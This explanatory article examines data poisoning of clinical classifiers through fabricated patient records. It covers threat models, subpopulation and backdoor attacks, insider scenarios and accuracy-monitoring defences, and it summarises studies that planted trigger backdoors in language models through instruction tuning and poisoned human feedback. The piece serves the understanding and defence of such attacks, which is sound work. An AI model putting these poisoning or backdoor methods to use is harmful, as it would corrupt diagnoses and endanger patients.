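# Poisoning clinical classifiers with fabricated patient records

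## How a clinical classifier learns, and how false records mislead it

A clinical classifier is a computer model that assigns a patient to a class, such as a diagnosis or a risk group, from recorded data. Developers collect past patient records, each labelled with the correct class, and a training algorithm finds the patterns of age, symptoms and test results that go with each class. *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues, 2020) surveys models of this kind that classify lung nodules in scans, diagnose diabetes from patient files and estimate a patient's risk of death.

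Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model makes mistakes. An attacker may use fabricated records, which describe invented patients as if they were real. If enough of these records show signs of a disease but are labeled "healthy", the model may start to miss that disease in real patients.

### From the clinic to a prediction

Thyroid disease is a good example because real records are public and short enough to read. The Garvan Institute in Sydney supplied 9,172 of them, dating from 1984 to early 1987. Each record contains 29 values, then a diagnosis, then an identifier, according to notes on the data at the University of Ottawa.

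Suppose a woman of 58 goes to a clinic feeling tired and cold. The doctor feels her neck for a goitre (a swollen thyroid), asks what medicines she takes and orders blood tests. The findings go into her electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of her diagnoses, measurements, treatments and notes. To make such files usable by a classifier, a developer chooses a fixed set of entries, called features, that is the same for every patient. In the Garvan records, the features include age, sex, pregnancy, past thyroid surgery, whether the patient takes thyroxine (a thyroid hormone prescribed when the body makes too little), and the blood level of TSH, the pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid. TSH usually rises when the thyroid is underactive. Another feature records whether anyone measured TSH. A question mark replaces any unknown value. No feature records tiredness, so that symptom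 is left out of the data the classifier receives.

Her doctor diagnoses hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid. That diagnosis becomes her record's label, the class that the model will treat as true. A dataset might have just two classes, "has hypothyroidism" and "does not", although one version of the Garvan data has 20. The model learns from a set of labelled records called the training set.

Developers hold back some labelled records as test data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines test data in its glossary of digital health terms as data not used in training the algorithm. Six of the thyroid databases in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets, are already divided into about 2,800 training records and 972 test records each. After training, the developer runs the model on the test records without the labels and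 counts how often its predictions match them.

In its January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that use AI, the FDA says its reviewers need to know whether the test data are independent of the training data (for example, drawn from entirely different clinical sites) and whether they were kept from the developers. This matters for poisoning because a test measures how often the classifier agrees with the labels. If the test records come from the same contaminated pool as the training records, some of the test labels are false too.

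A model that passes testing is used on patients who have not yet been diagnosed. It takes a patient's features, without a label, and outputs a predicted class.

### Why the model cannot check a label

Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the predictions come as close as possible to the target values in the training data. That is how the FDA describes model fitting in its glossary, and the formula is short. Write $x_i$ for the features of patient $i$, $y_i$ for her label and $f_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. For $n$ patients, the algorithm looks for the $\theta$ that minimises

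$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where the loss $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the prediction departs from the label. The label enters only as the thing to match. The formula has no further term for what was actually wrong with the patient, and it could not have one, since the algorithm has no access to her. If a patient has hypothyroidism and her label reads "healthy", the model incurs a penalty for getting her diagnosis right.

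So the accuracy of a label depends on whoever supplied it. The FDA uses the term "reference standard" for the best available truth about a patient's condition, and in its draft guidance it asks manufacturers to describe how they established that standard and how uncertain it is. A reputable supplier helps, but Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, point out in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that a developer still cannot be sure a dataset is correct, because an attack may have happened before the supplier passed the data on.

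The thyroid archive contains a small example of the problem, though nothing suggests an attacker was involved. According to a note accompanying two further files in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, one of them on hypothyroidism, Ross Quinlan, who documented the data, believes they "have been corrupted". A training algorithm will fit those two files as readily as the others. Developers can run separate software to flag records that look out of place among their neighbours, but it compares records with each other and cannot check them against the patient.

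False labels can reverse a model's prediction. If 100 real patients share a pattern of results and 80 of them have the disease, a simple model that goes with the majority of past cases with that pattern predicts disease. Now someone adds 100 invented records with the same pattern, all labelled healthy. The model counts 80 cases of disease in 200 records, or 40%, and predicts that the next such patient is healthy, although four in five real patients with these results still have the disease. Real classifiers are more complicated.

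### Four aims that are easy to confuse

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what access and knowledge, and for what purpose. People who write about poisoning often conflate attackers' different goals. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes these goals by the inputs on which the attacker wants errors and those on which the attacker wants the model to work as before. The attacker adds $m$ poisoned records to a training set of $n$ genuine ones, and the algorithm minimises the loss over all the records. The poisoning rate is $m/(n+m)$, a share of the whole training set and not of the records with one particular pattern.

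An attacker who wants to lower a classifier's overall accuracy tries to cause errors on all kinds of input, so that the model becomes useless. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists early cases from computer security in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, including a 2008 attack that made spam filters block more legitimate mail. A thyroid classifier attacked this way would miss sick patients and wrongly diagnose healthy ones. It would also score poorly on routine accuracy tests, which is why NIST considers such attacks usually detectable.

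Misclassifying a whole class is the aim that matters most for fabricated patient records. The attacker picks a group of patients for the model to misclassify, called the target class, and wants everyone else's predictions to stay the same. Jagielski and colleagues call this a subpopulation attack and place it between misclassifying as many inputs as possible and misclassifying a small fixed set. They define a subpopulation loosely, as inputs that lie close together by some measure of distance, so the group need not match a diagnosis. It could be everyone with hypothyroidism, or only the older men who have it.

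The error affects patients the attacker has never heard of, and nobody has to tamper with their records, because they already have the features that lead the model to misclassify them. Jagielski and colleagues tested the idea on census data, photographs of objects and faces, and film reviews, but not on medical data. Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues had earlier tested poisoning on health data, including data on hypothyroidism, in *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*. Whether developers notice the damage depends on how they test. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign model that fails only on stop signs, which make up so little of the test set that overall accuracy barely changes. A tester would do better to measure sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom the model correctly identifies, separately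 for each class.

An attacker might instead want the model to misclassify one chosen patient. NIST mostly uses "targeted poisoning" to mean this kind of attack, on a small number of samples selected in advance. The attacker has to know the exact target while poisoning the data, an assumption that Jagielski and colleagues consider "not always realistic". In a clinic, the attacker would often have to predict the results of blood tests that the patient has not yet had. The attack is not designed to affect new patients, but the model might also misclassify people with very similar results.

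The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, a learned error that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the first well-known demonstration, from 2017, the trigger was a small patch on an image. Berghoff and colleagues explain that ordinary data almost never contain the trigger, so general performance does not suffer and tests on ordinary data reveal very little. But a backdoor has no effect until somebody places the trigger in a new input, and NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data at prediction time. For a clinical classifier, an attacker would need access to the training set and later to the patient's record, whereas a class-wide attack requires access only to the training set.

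Part of the confusion comes from the names. Berghoff and colleagues class harm to one subset of the data as a focused kind of "availability" attack, and they use the same heading for a general loss of accuracy. NIST and the 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* discuss it under targeted poisoning. Qayyum and colleagues divide attacks by the type of error, so that an "integrity" attack produces more false negatives (sick people classified as healthy) and an "availability" attack more false positives. An attack that hid hypothyroidism could therefore be called an availability attack, targeted poisoning or an integrity attack, so readers can't reliably compare papers by their headings alone.

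### What does not count as poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training set alone and alters an input at the moment of prediction. Qayyum and colleagues cite demonstrations against models that analyze retinal photographs, skin images and chest X-rays. In its draft guidance, the FDA lists evasion and poisoning as separate threats. It describes poisoning as "deliberately injecting inauthentic or maliciously modified data", with medical diagnosis as an example of what is at risk, and evasion as crafting or changing input samples to deceive a finished model. Evasion doesn't change the model's parameters, so the error is confined to altered inputs, whereas a poisoned model keeps making its error on genuine patient records until somebody retrains or withdraws it.

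In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters directly. NIST associates it mainly with federated learning, where several institutions train one model by sharing model updates but not patient records, and with suppliers who insert malicious code into a model. Adding fabricated records is data poisoning, even if the hospital that holds them takes part in a federated project.

Wrong labels are common even without an attacker. Qayyum and colleagues report that expert clinicians disagree even on well-defined diagnostic tasks. Experts are also scarce and hard to engage for labelling, so trainees or software often do it. Berghoff and colleagues say that up to 30% of labels in some datasets are unintentionally wrong. Their article mainly concerns computer vision, so the figure is not an estimate for hospital records.

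The training algorithm handles honest mistakes and deliberate falsehoods in exactly the same way, but only the deliberate ones count as poisoning. The pattern of errors seems a fair but only rough guide to telling them apart, since careless errors tend to scatter while an attacker concentrates on a target class. Faulty labelling software can mislabel the same kind of patient every time, and from the data alone the result could look much like an attack.

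Label flipping is similar to fabrication, but it changes the labels of existing records and leaves their other values alone. It is poisoning when someone does it deliberately, though the patients are real and only the diagnosis is false. (NIST uses the term more broadly, for any training examples with incorrect or altered labels.) Qayyum and colleagues suggest that in healthcare it may be difficult or even impossible to manipulate existing training data, while adding new records might be relatively easy. This is their judgement, and they do not measure it.

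Synthetic data are generated records that their makers openly identify as synthetic. The FDA's glossary describes them as artificial data, for instance from a statistical model or computer simulation, meant to mimic the properties and relationships in real patient data without containing information about any real individual. Developers use them to protect privacy, test software or enlarge a dataset that is too small, a frequent problem with rare diseases. Under the draft guidance, a company that relies on synthetic data in a submission to the FDA should explain how it generated them and why they suit the purpose.

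A fabricated record could hold the same values as a synthetic one, but only the synthetic record is declared to be artificial. A developer who knows that 500 records came from a simulation can study the simulation, weight those records differently or leave them out. Synthetic records may also have wrong labels if the method that generated them was poor, but the developer then knows where to look for the fault. The declaration is part of the data's provenance, the documented origin of each record and every later change to it. A fabricated record has a false provenance or none.

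## The study that first tested this on health data

By 2014, security researchers had been poisoning models for several years, mostly outside medicine. Spam filters were an early target because they keep learning from incoming mail, so senders supply part of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey of the field, describes an attack on one type of filter that worked even though the attacker knew very little about the model. The survey also covers an experiment by Battista Biggio and colleagues on the support vector machine, an algorithm that draws a boundary between two classes. The training examples nearest the boundary determine where it runs, so a single example can shift it a great deal. Biggio and colleagues added one poisoned example to a set of handwritten digits, and the model's error rose to between 15% and 20%. Attacks of this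 kind relied on detailed knowledge of the target, including its training data and the settings of its learning algorithm.

Mozaffari Kermani and three colleagues appear to have been the first to test poisoning attacks on health data. Their article came out online on 30 July 2014 and in print in November 2015, so citations may give either year. They took it as known that malicious training data could compromise some algorithms, and contributed a single approach that they tried on a range of algorithms and health datasets.

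### Six algorithms and five datasets

The experiments used six learning algorithms and five healthcare datasets. The researchers used a procedure to generate artificial records that suited the attacker's aim, then added them to the training set without needing to change any genuine record. The study therefore directly tests fabricated records, and its results apply only loosely to label flipping.

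The attacker could aim either to make the model more likely to assign patients to a chosen class, which can produce the class-wide error described earlier, or to cause arbitrary errors. Qayyum and colleagues cite the study in their survey and describe the attacker's objective as preventing a diagnosis of hypothyroidism. They mention no other disease in connection with the study, so a reader who knew it only from the survey could think it was just about the thyroid.

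An attacker could also try to make the classifier diagnose people with a disease they don't have. Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues considered the harm in both directions. Hindering a diagnosis may threaten a patient's life. A false diagnosis distresses the patient and may lead users to distrust the model and even abandon the whole system. Niraj Jha, one of the four authors, later co-wrote *Smart Healthcare* (Yin, Akmandor and colleagues, 2018), a book-length review of medical devices and software. In it, he and his co-authors warn that false alerts and wrong diagnoses, whether intentional or not, can make users lose confidence in a system and lead to its discontinuation.

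The free abstract does not give the error rates before and after each attack, the poisoning rates or the number of genuine records, and it does not name the five datasets or the six algorithms. The IEEE, which publishes the journal, sells the full article by subscription. Qayyum and colleagues supply the thyroid example but give no figures either.

Two of the missing figures matter most, and they need to be read together. Write $D$ for the genuine training set, $P$ for the added records and $A$ for the learning algorithm, so that $A(D)$ is the model trained on genuine records alone. For an attack meant to hide a disease, the damage is the loss of sensitivity

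$$\Delta = \text{sens}\big(A(D)\big) - \text{sens}\big(A(D \cup P)\big)$$

measured on genuine patients whose diagnoses are correct. The other figure is the poisoning rate. Suppose the genuine training set has 2,800 records, about the size of the public thyroid sets. A poisoning rate of 1% then takes 28 invented patients. A rate of 30%, which *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* gives as the usual upper limit in published work, takes 1,200, and they would enlarge the dataset by more than 40%. The same $\Delta$ would be alarming in the first case and much less so in the second, since somebody might well notice 1,200 extra patients. Without both figures, the most one can take from the abstract is that the attacks worked to some degree.

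### One approach for every algorithm

Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues call their approach "algorithm-independent" because it uses the same general procedure whichever algorithm the developer has chosen. The attack in the earlier work on support vector machines was derived from the mathematics of that one algorithm, and other common algorithms work quite differently. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of questions, such as whether TSH is above a certain level. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new patient the label of the most similar past patients. It has no boundary equation, so an attack that works by solving one would have to be redesigned from scratch.

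This approach can work because all these algorithms learn to match labels they cannot check. They generalise from the records in different ways, which affects how much a given set of false records will change their predictions.

After a similar approach had worked on six algorithms, switching to a different algorithm looked like a much less reliable defence. A hospital that had learned only of Biggio's experiment might reasonably have concluded that support vector machines were fragile and chosen another algorithm. Developers could also now compare algorithms under one attack procedure, whereas previously each had faced a different attack.

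The term describes the procedure and does not mean that the damage was equal. One of the six algorithms may have held up far better than the rest, but the abstract does not include a ranking, which would help a developer. If the researchers trained every algorithm on every dataset, they had thirty combinations to compare, and an average over thirty can hide several failures. The abstract also leaves open whether the attacker has to know which algorithm the developer uses, since a procedure can be the same for all algorithms and still require that knowledge.

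### What the attacker knows

The threat model considers attackers who have the training dataset, attackers who have only statistics about it (perhaps figures such as the average and range of each test result), and attackers who have no access to it at all. Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues report that attacks with less than full access were still possible but less effective, and that attacks without any access worked only "in some cases".

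The study suggests that privacy rules restricting who can read patient records make it harder, but not impossible, to poison a model trained on them. The abstract also lacks a figure for how much harder, so a hospital cannot tell from it how much protection confidentiality provides. If an attack that lowers a model's sensitivity by 40 percentage points with full access to the records still lowers it by 35 without that access, confidentiality provides almost no protection against poisoning, whereas if the loss shrinks to 2 points, it prevents most of the damage.

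Security papers usually describe an attacker's knowledge more broadly. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* lists five things an attacker may know: the features, the type of classifier, the learning algorithm, its settings and the training data. An attacker who knows all five and any defences has a "white-box" view of the model. The three levels in the 2014 study concern only the training data. Even at the third level, the attacker presumably must know the features, since a record with the wrong entries would not fit the dataset.

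All three levels also describe what the attacker can read. The abstract assumes that the attacker can add records in every case. Reading and adding are separate permissions. A clinic that contributes to a shared dataset may not be allowed to see other clinics' records, while a researcher licensed to study the data can read all of it but add nothing. The study therefore provides more information about the clinic's position than one might expect, given that the researchers had access to all the data. It doesn't report how many people are in that position or what checks their records go through.

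### A countermeasure that watches accuracy

Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues also proposed a defence that tracks accuracy metrics and looks for deviations in them. They benchmarked its effectiveness, but the abstract gives no results, such as the share of attacks detected or the number of false alarms, so we can't judge from it whether the defence worked.

A developer who monitors accuracy usually tests the model on a set of trusted records, retrains it when new data arrive, and tests it again. If a metric has changed by more than a chosen amount, someone investigates before the new version goes into use.

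The defence uses several metrics, which helps because overall accuracy can stay high even when a model misses many more patients. In a hypothetical test set of 972 patients, 60 have hypothyroidism. The model finds 54 of the 60 and wrongly diagnoses 20 healthy people, so its accuracy is 97.3%. After retraining on poisoned data, it finds only 30 of the 60 and makes the same 20 false diagnoses. Accuracy falls only to 94.9%, while sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%.

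Sensitivity is a noisier measure, though, because it depends on only the 60 sick patients. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{60}} \approx 0.039$$

so a different sample of 60 patients could easily give a result 4 percentage points higher or lower by chance. A developer who sets the alarm at 3 points will investigate a great many accidents. One who sets it at 15 will miss a real loss of 10. For a rare disease, with perhaps a dozen cases in the test set, the choice is worse still.

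The defence also needs a baseline. The attacks in the study apply to both fixed and evolving datasets. A fixed dataset is collected once, like the Garvan thyroid records from the 1980s. An evolving dataset keeps growing, as when a hospital adds each month's patients and retrains its model. Watching for deviations seems better suited to evolving datasets. If a model performed well in March and badly in April, the records added in between are the obvious place to look. If false records were in the dataset from the start, the first measurement already includes their effect, and the developer may have no earlier figure to compare it with. The developer would then need a model trained on other data, or an independent estimate of how accurate the classifier should be.

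Accuracy can also fall without an attack. Qayyum and colleagues cite work on health records in which models that predicted death and length of hospital stay did worse when researchers trained them on older data and tested them on later patients. They add that performance drops significantly when a model trained on scans from one imaging centre is used at another. An alarm is therefore a sign that something has changed, and a person has to find out whether the cause is an attacker, a new laboratory machine or a different mix of patients. Even when the cause is an attack, a drop in accuracy does not show which records are false.

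In *Using XAI Techniques to Detect Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks on Healthcare Applications*, Megdadi and Butt (2025) later tried to get around some of these problems. They also studied hypothyroid diagnosis, but instead tracked how strongly chosen features influence the model. Their method needs some prior knowledge of what the attacker wants.

### Relevance to systems in use

The study provides good evidence for the fairly narrow claim that added records can cause conventional learning algorithms to make mistakes on health data, including mistakes in a direction the attacker chooses. It is much weaker evidence of how vulnerable any particular hospital is. The researchers controlled the training sets, so they could easily add records. A real attacker would have to get fabricated patients into a real dataset and past any checks on it, and the abstract doesn't describe a test of that step.

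Later writers can make the study seem to show more than it does. Qayyum and colleagues cite it as their example of a poisoning attack in healthcare, a few lines after remarking that it might be easy to add records. The study can't support that remark, because it assumes that the attacker can add them. It is also the only poisoning experiment they describe in that discussion, although it had appeared online six years earlier, which suggests that they had little other experimental work on medical data to draw on.

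Elsewhere in the same survey, they warn that excellent performance in a controlled laboratory "is not evidence of safety". The warning is aimed at developers who cite a model's high test scores, but it seems fair to apply it to attacks too. An attack that succeeds on a prepared dataset shows that the algorithm is vulnerable to it, but does not measure the risk to patients.

When the poisoning study went online, the US health system was turning to electronic records and decision-support software (programs that offer clinicians suggestions drawn from patient data), according to Yin and colleagues, helped by a 2009 law that came with $27 billion in federal money. The results they cite as evidence of expert-level performance all came later. In 2016, a system called Deep Patient learned from the records of 700,000 people to predict 78 diseases. In 2017, one neural network matched 21 dermatologists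 at classifying skin cancer, and another, with 121 layers, beat the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia. Qayyum and colleagues call the six models in the 2014 study "conventional". Today's clinical systems also include language models for documentation and decision support, which *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* covers.

Some of the study's reasoning applies to these newer models, because a large network that learns from labelled records is also trained to match the labels. But the study tested six older algorithms, so its results cannot show how large the effect would be in a newer model. A network trained on hundreds of thousands of patients could be more or less sensitive to a given share of false records than a decision tree trained on a few thousand.

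There is also little sign that the study changed practice in its first few years. Yin and colleagues wrote in 2018 that "most smart healthcare systems overlook security". The vulnerabilities they list there are in devices such as insulin pumps and pacemakers, where an attacker interferes with the equipment itself. Their review does mention hypothyroid diagnosis, but as one of seven applications on which researchers tested a way to reduce the amount of data that sensors transmit.

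Finally, a wrong classification does not by itself harm a patient. The woman with the underactive thyroid has a high TSH result in her file, and a doctor who reads it can make the diagnosis whatever the classifier predicts. The poisoned classifier does the most damage in a clinic that relies on it to decide whose results a doctor looks at.

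## The view that medicine is unusually exposed

In the 2014 experiments, the attacker could already add records to the training set. Some researchers argue that many people in health care can do the same, and that medicine is therefore more exposed to poisoning than most other fields. The fullest case for this view is *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, which Farhad Abtahi, Fernando Seoane, Iván Pau and Mario Vega-Barbas published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in January 2026. They used results from 41 security studies, published between 2019 and 2025, to work out what similar attacks might do in eight imagined health care settings, but ran no experiments of their own.

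### Who could add the records

The attacker in most of these settings is an employee with an ordinary job. Abtahi and colleagues mention radiology technicians, pathology staff, clinical data analysts, research coordinators and people who maintain electronic health records. Such a person knows roughly what kind of model the developers are training, but has no access to its code, the computers that train it or the software that runs it in the clinic. The attacker can access only the data that the job already covers. Passwords and firewalls offer little protection because the employee is authorized to use that data.

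An attacker might want to harm a particular group of patients, sabotage an employer, damage a rival hospital or make money. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that an insurer might want to pay fewer claims, or a drug company to influence prescribing. They don't cite a case of anyone attacking a clinical model for such reasons.

Insiders have put invented data into medical records for other reasons. The U.S. Department of Justice press release *Florida Study Coordinator Sentenced in Scheme to Falsify Clinical Drug Trial Data* describes a study manager at a Miami research firm who admitted falsifying data so that people seemed to be taking part in drug trials when they were not. A judge sentenced him to 30 months in prison and ordered him to pay $2.1 million in restitution. In another case, the department reported that a doctor and a study coordinator had falsified records to make it look as though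 children were attending visits in an asthma drug trial.

These cases seem to me better evidence of insider access than anything in the article, since they involve real staff, real institutions and records of things that never happened. They are weaker evidence of a threat to classifiers, because nobody in either case was trying to mislead a model. People who fake trial data for profit presumably want the results to look unremarkable, whereas a poisoner needs records containing a false pattern for the model to learn. A fairly ordinary check also exposed the asthma scheme. According to the FDA, the drug's manufacturer found problems when it reviewed the trial data and reported them to the agency. However, schemes that nobody caught would not appear in press releases.

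Statistics on data breaches are only a limited guide to how often employees insert false data. *Verizon*, a HIPAA Journal article on the health care figures in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), counts 1,438 confirmed breaches in the sector and attributes 19% of breaches to internal actors. That figure includes accidents, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that health care is among the industries most affected by staff mistakes, often because someone sends information to the wrong recipient. Deliberate misuse of access accounts for 3% of breaches across all industries in Verizon's data. A breach also usually means that data got out, so these counts would probably miss an employee who quietly inserted false data.

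### Why more contributors could mean more exposure

Training data for medical models may come from hundreds of places, including hospitals, outpatient clinics, imaging centres, laboratories and monitoring devices in patients' homes. Abtahi and colleagues regard each as a point where someone could introduce false data. The arithmetic behind this worry is simple. Suppose that each of $k$ institutions has the same independent probability $p$ of employing someone who would poison its data. The probability that at least one of them does is

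$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With 50 institutions and a $p$ of 1%, the result is about 39%. With a $p$ of 1 in 10,000, it is about 0.5%. The article contains no estimate of $p$, and it is hard to see where one would come from at present. So the argument shows that exposure grows with the number of contributors, but a hospital can't use it to judge whether the exposure is large.

Pooling data may also make false records harder to spot. The preprint of the article, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025), gives an example in which 50 institutions build a dataset of a million samples and 250 of the samples from one institution are false. The false samples make up about 1.25% of that institution's data and 0.025% of the whole dataset. Abtahi and colleagues consider the smaller share invisible to statistical checks. But the institution probably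 has a much better chance of noticing the false samples than the people who manage the pool, since they are 50 times as concentrated in its own data.

Abtahi and colleagues hold that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough for an attack whatever the size of the dataset, so pooling more records would not dilute the false ones enough to make them harmless. They rely partly on *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study of general language models by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025). Much of the case for unusual exposure depends on this claim. If the share of false records matters instead, joining a big consortium gives a hospital some protection, and the extra contributors are less of a worry.

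In federated learning, hospitals share only model updates, so none of them can inspect the records behind another's update. Some projects use Byzantine-robust aggregation, which discards or limits updates that are very different from the rest. Abtahi and colleagues judge this inadequate against a sophisticated attacker. They point out that in a consortium of 50 hospitals, one malicious member could pass an error on to the other 49.

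They see the same danger on a much larger scale in the European Health Data Space, an EU project to connect health data from 27 countries and about 450 million patients. They count each country's data authority as a possible point of attack, and note that some will have weaker security than others. But they think the differences between countries could also help defenders. Models trained on patients from different countries are unlikely to have identical faults, so if one country's model starts to give different results from the rest, somebody can investigate. This applies to other large collaborations too, and it weakens the idea that more contributors simply mean more danger. They want the European Commission to include security requirements in the measures it must adopt by March 2027 to put the project into operation.

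Shared vendors create a different sort of exposure. Many hospitals buy a model or adapt one that a company has already trained, and the authors estimate that a single poisoned product could affect 50 to 200 institutions. They cite as a precedent the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders tampered with a company's software before it went out to thousands of organisations. The attack shows that suppliers can spread a hidden fault widely, but it targeted program code, so it doesn't show that anyone could do the same by poisoning medical data. Suppliers are also a weak point in health care more generally. The HIPAA Journal reports that about 32% of the sector's breaches involved third parties.

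Abtahi and colleagues argue that a hospital would not avoid the problem by building its own models, and I find them persuasive. The same staff would still contribute the data, the developers would probably start from someone else's pretrained model, and the hospital's security team is likely to be smaller than a large vendor's.

The preprint describes medicine's attack surface (the set of places where an attacker could get in) as substantially larger than that of most other domains, but neither version of the article measures any other domain. A hospital at least knows whom it employs, whereas in some other domains an attacker doesn't need to be an employee. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) were worried about chatbots trained partly on examples that members of the public submit.

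I think the better argument for treating medicine as special is that an attack could be hard to detect once the false records are in. Harm to patients can take years to show up in outcomes, and privacy law can make it harder to compare records across institutions. Because medicine also has a long history of unequal care, if a model began to miss cancers mainly in one ethnic group, people might well blame an unrepresentative dataset and never consider that someone had done it on purpose.

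### The eight scenarios

Abtahi and colleagues group their eight scenarios by the part of the system under attack, and they don't rate their confidence in any of them as high. A high rating would mean that studies relevant to health care support the scenario directly. Medium means the support comes from similar studies in related fields, and low means they had to extrapolate with significant uncertainty.

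| Part of the system | What goes wrong | Attacker | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | A radiology model misses pneumonia in certain groups of patients | Hospital insider | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Type of model | A language model gives biased advice about medication | Insider with access to feedback data | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Type of model | A scheduling system favours certain providers | Hospital insider | 3–6 months | Medium |
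| Infrastructure | A federated model misclassifies rare cancers | A compromised institution | Over 1 year | Medium |
| Infrastructure | Coordinated false patient visits distort health records | An organised group | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
| Resource allocation | A transplant model favours certain centres or groups | Insider at the allocation network | 3–5 years | Low |
| Resource allocation | A crisis triage model gives some groups lower priority | Insider with access to past records | Over 1 year | Low |
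| Supply chain | A vendor's model carries a hidden fault into many hospitals | A state, a vendor's employee or a competitor | Over 1 year | Medium |

The false-visit scenario has attracted attention because it requires no break-in. People give invented histories at real appointments, and the health system stores them as genuine. Its low rating matters here because it is the scenario closest to fabricating whole patient records. The authors describe it as novel and know of no precedent.

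Two of the other scenarios come close to a class-wide error. The federated model misclassifies rare cancers, but the attacker submits poisoned model updates, so this is model poisoning. In the radiology scenario, an insider adds false images and the model then misses pneumonia in a certain kind of patient. Abtahi and colleagues treat this as a backdoor whose trigger is a characteristic of the patients. It could equally be a subpopulation attack, in the loose sense that Jagielski and colleagues gave the term, because nobody has to tamper with a new patient's scan. This blurs the distinction between a backdoor and a class-wide error. The best-known experiments behind the scenario used triggers that an attacker adds, and it is not obvious that a patient's age or ethnicity would work as reliably.

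The journal version adds the confidence ratings and softens the preprint's language. The preprint describes the challenges of detecting a poisoned transplant model as "insurmountable", while the journal version calls them "significant". In *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), an interview with his university, Karolinska Institutet, Abtahi answered no when asked whether such attacks are already happening in health care. He explained that the cases are hypothetical and meant to encourage prevention.

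Even so, the journal article concludes that data poisoning will occur in clinical AI and that only the timing is uncertain. The scenarios do not support a claim that strong. They describe what a determined person might achieve, and the article does not estimate how many such people there are.

### How long an attack might go unnoticed

Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detecting a poisoned model would commonly take 6 to 12 months, and could take years where many institutions share a model or privacy rules limit monitoring. They assume that the model passes its tests before release. They think it would then be discovered if a study of patient outcomes found one group doing worse than expected, if several errors happened to occur close together and prompted an investigation, or if someone who knew about the attack talked. Outcome studies need enough cases to distinguish a difference from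 chance, and collecting them takes a long time in a small field. US hospitals perform only about 40,000 transplants a year, and it takes years to learn how well an organ was matched, so the estimate for the transplant scenario is three to five years.

This reasoning is sensible, but the numbers are expert judgement, as the authors acknowledge in a note on their methods. A footnote to one of the estimates in the preprint reads "no direct measurement available". The authors cite no poisoned clinical model in real use, so they had no actual case in which to measure how long discovery took.

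The estimates also vary within the article. Only two of the eight scenarios have a range of 6 to 12 months, and five are longer than a year. Elsewhere the range is 6 to 24 months, and according to the conclusion, detection often takes 12 to 24 months or more. I read these estimates as an informed guess that discovery would take months or years rather than days. Planning an inspection schedule around the exact figures would be a mistake.

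The article's one real example of a lasting systematic error is the race adjustment in formulas that doctors used for decades to estimate kidney function. The adjustment delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until its removal in 2022. This shows that a biased calculation can affect patients for decades, even in a closely watched part of medicine. But anyone could read the adjustment, and it survived because doctors accepted it, so we can't infer from it how long a hidden error would last once people began to look.

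### What the underlying experiments tested

The scenarios depend on the studies behind them, and here the article is weaker than its abstract suggests. The article gave priority to studies that reported reproducible attacks with quantitative results. This is a reasonable way to find out what attackers can do but a poor way to find out how often attacks fail, because a study in which poisoning did little damage would have been less likely to be included.

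Abtahi and colleagues say in their abstract that attackers with 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise "health care AI systems", typically with a success rate of at least 60%. Their supporting table lists each type of model beside a medical application, such as clinical documentation or radiology. Another column shows that most of the studies were laboratory tests on general data or simulations, though it also mentions "some medical imaging datasets". The article lists ten supplementary references for the table, but the main references are worth checking individually.

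The main reference for language models in clinical documentation and diagnosis is the study by Wan and colleagues. They trained models to judge whether a text was positive or negative in tone, or whether it was toxic, and used the name of a fictional spy as the trigger. The larger models misjudged nearly all the negative texts that mentioned him, while their accuracy on ordinary text stayed the same. The result is impressive, but these tasks are very different from diagnosis. The table also cites the study for federated training across several institutions, which the experiment did not include.

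In discussing clinical decision support, the article cites Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) as evidence that attacks succeed with less than 1% of the training data poisoned. They used general chat data. Poisoning at that rate was enough to corrupt an intermediate model, but in their main tests about 5% of the annotations had to be false for the effect to survive the full training process. They describe this kind of training as surprisingly robust to poisoned annotations, which the article does not convey.

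The leading reference for medical images is a later version of *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in models that read handwritten digits and recognised street signs, so that, for instance, a model mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign. Their attacker was also far more powerful than a radiology technician, because they assumed that the victim had outsourced training to the attacker, who could change the training procedure as well as the data. Abtahi and colleagues' insider has no such access. Gu and colleagues' study is still relevant because they created the backdoors mostly with poisoned training data, but it doesn't show that an insider with routine access could do the same.

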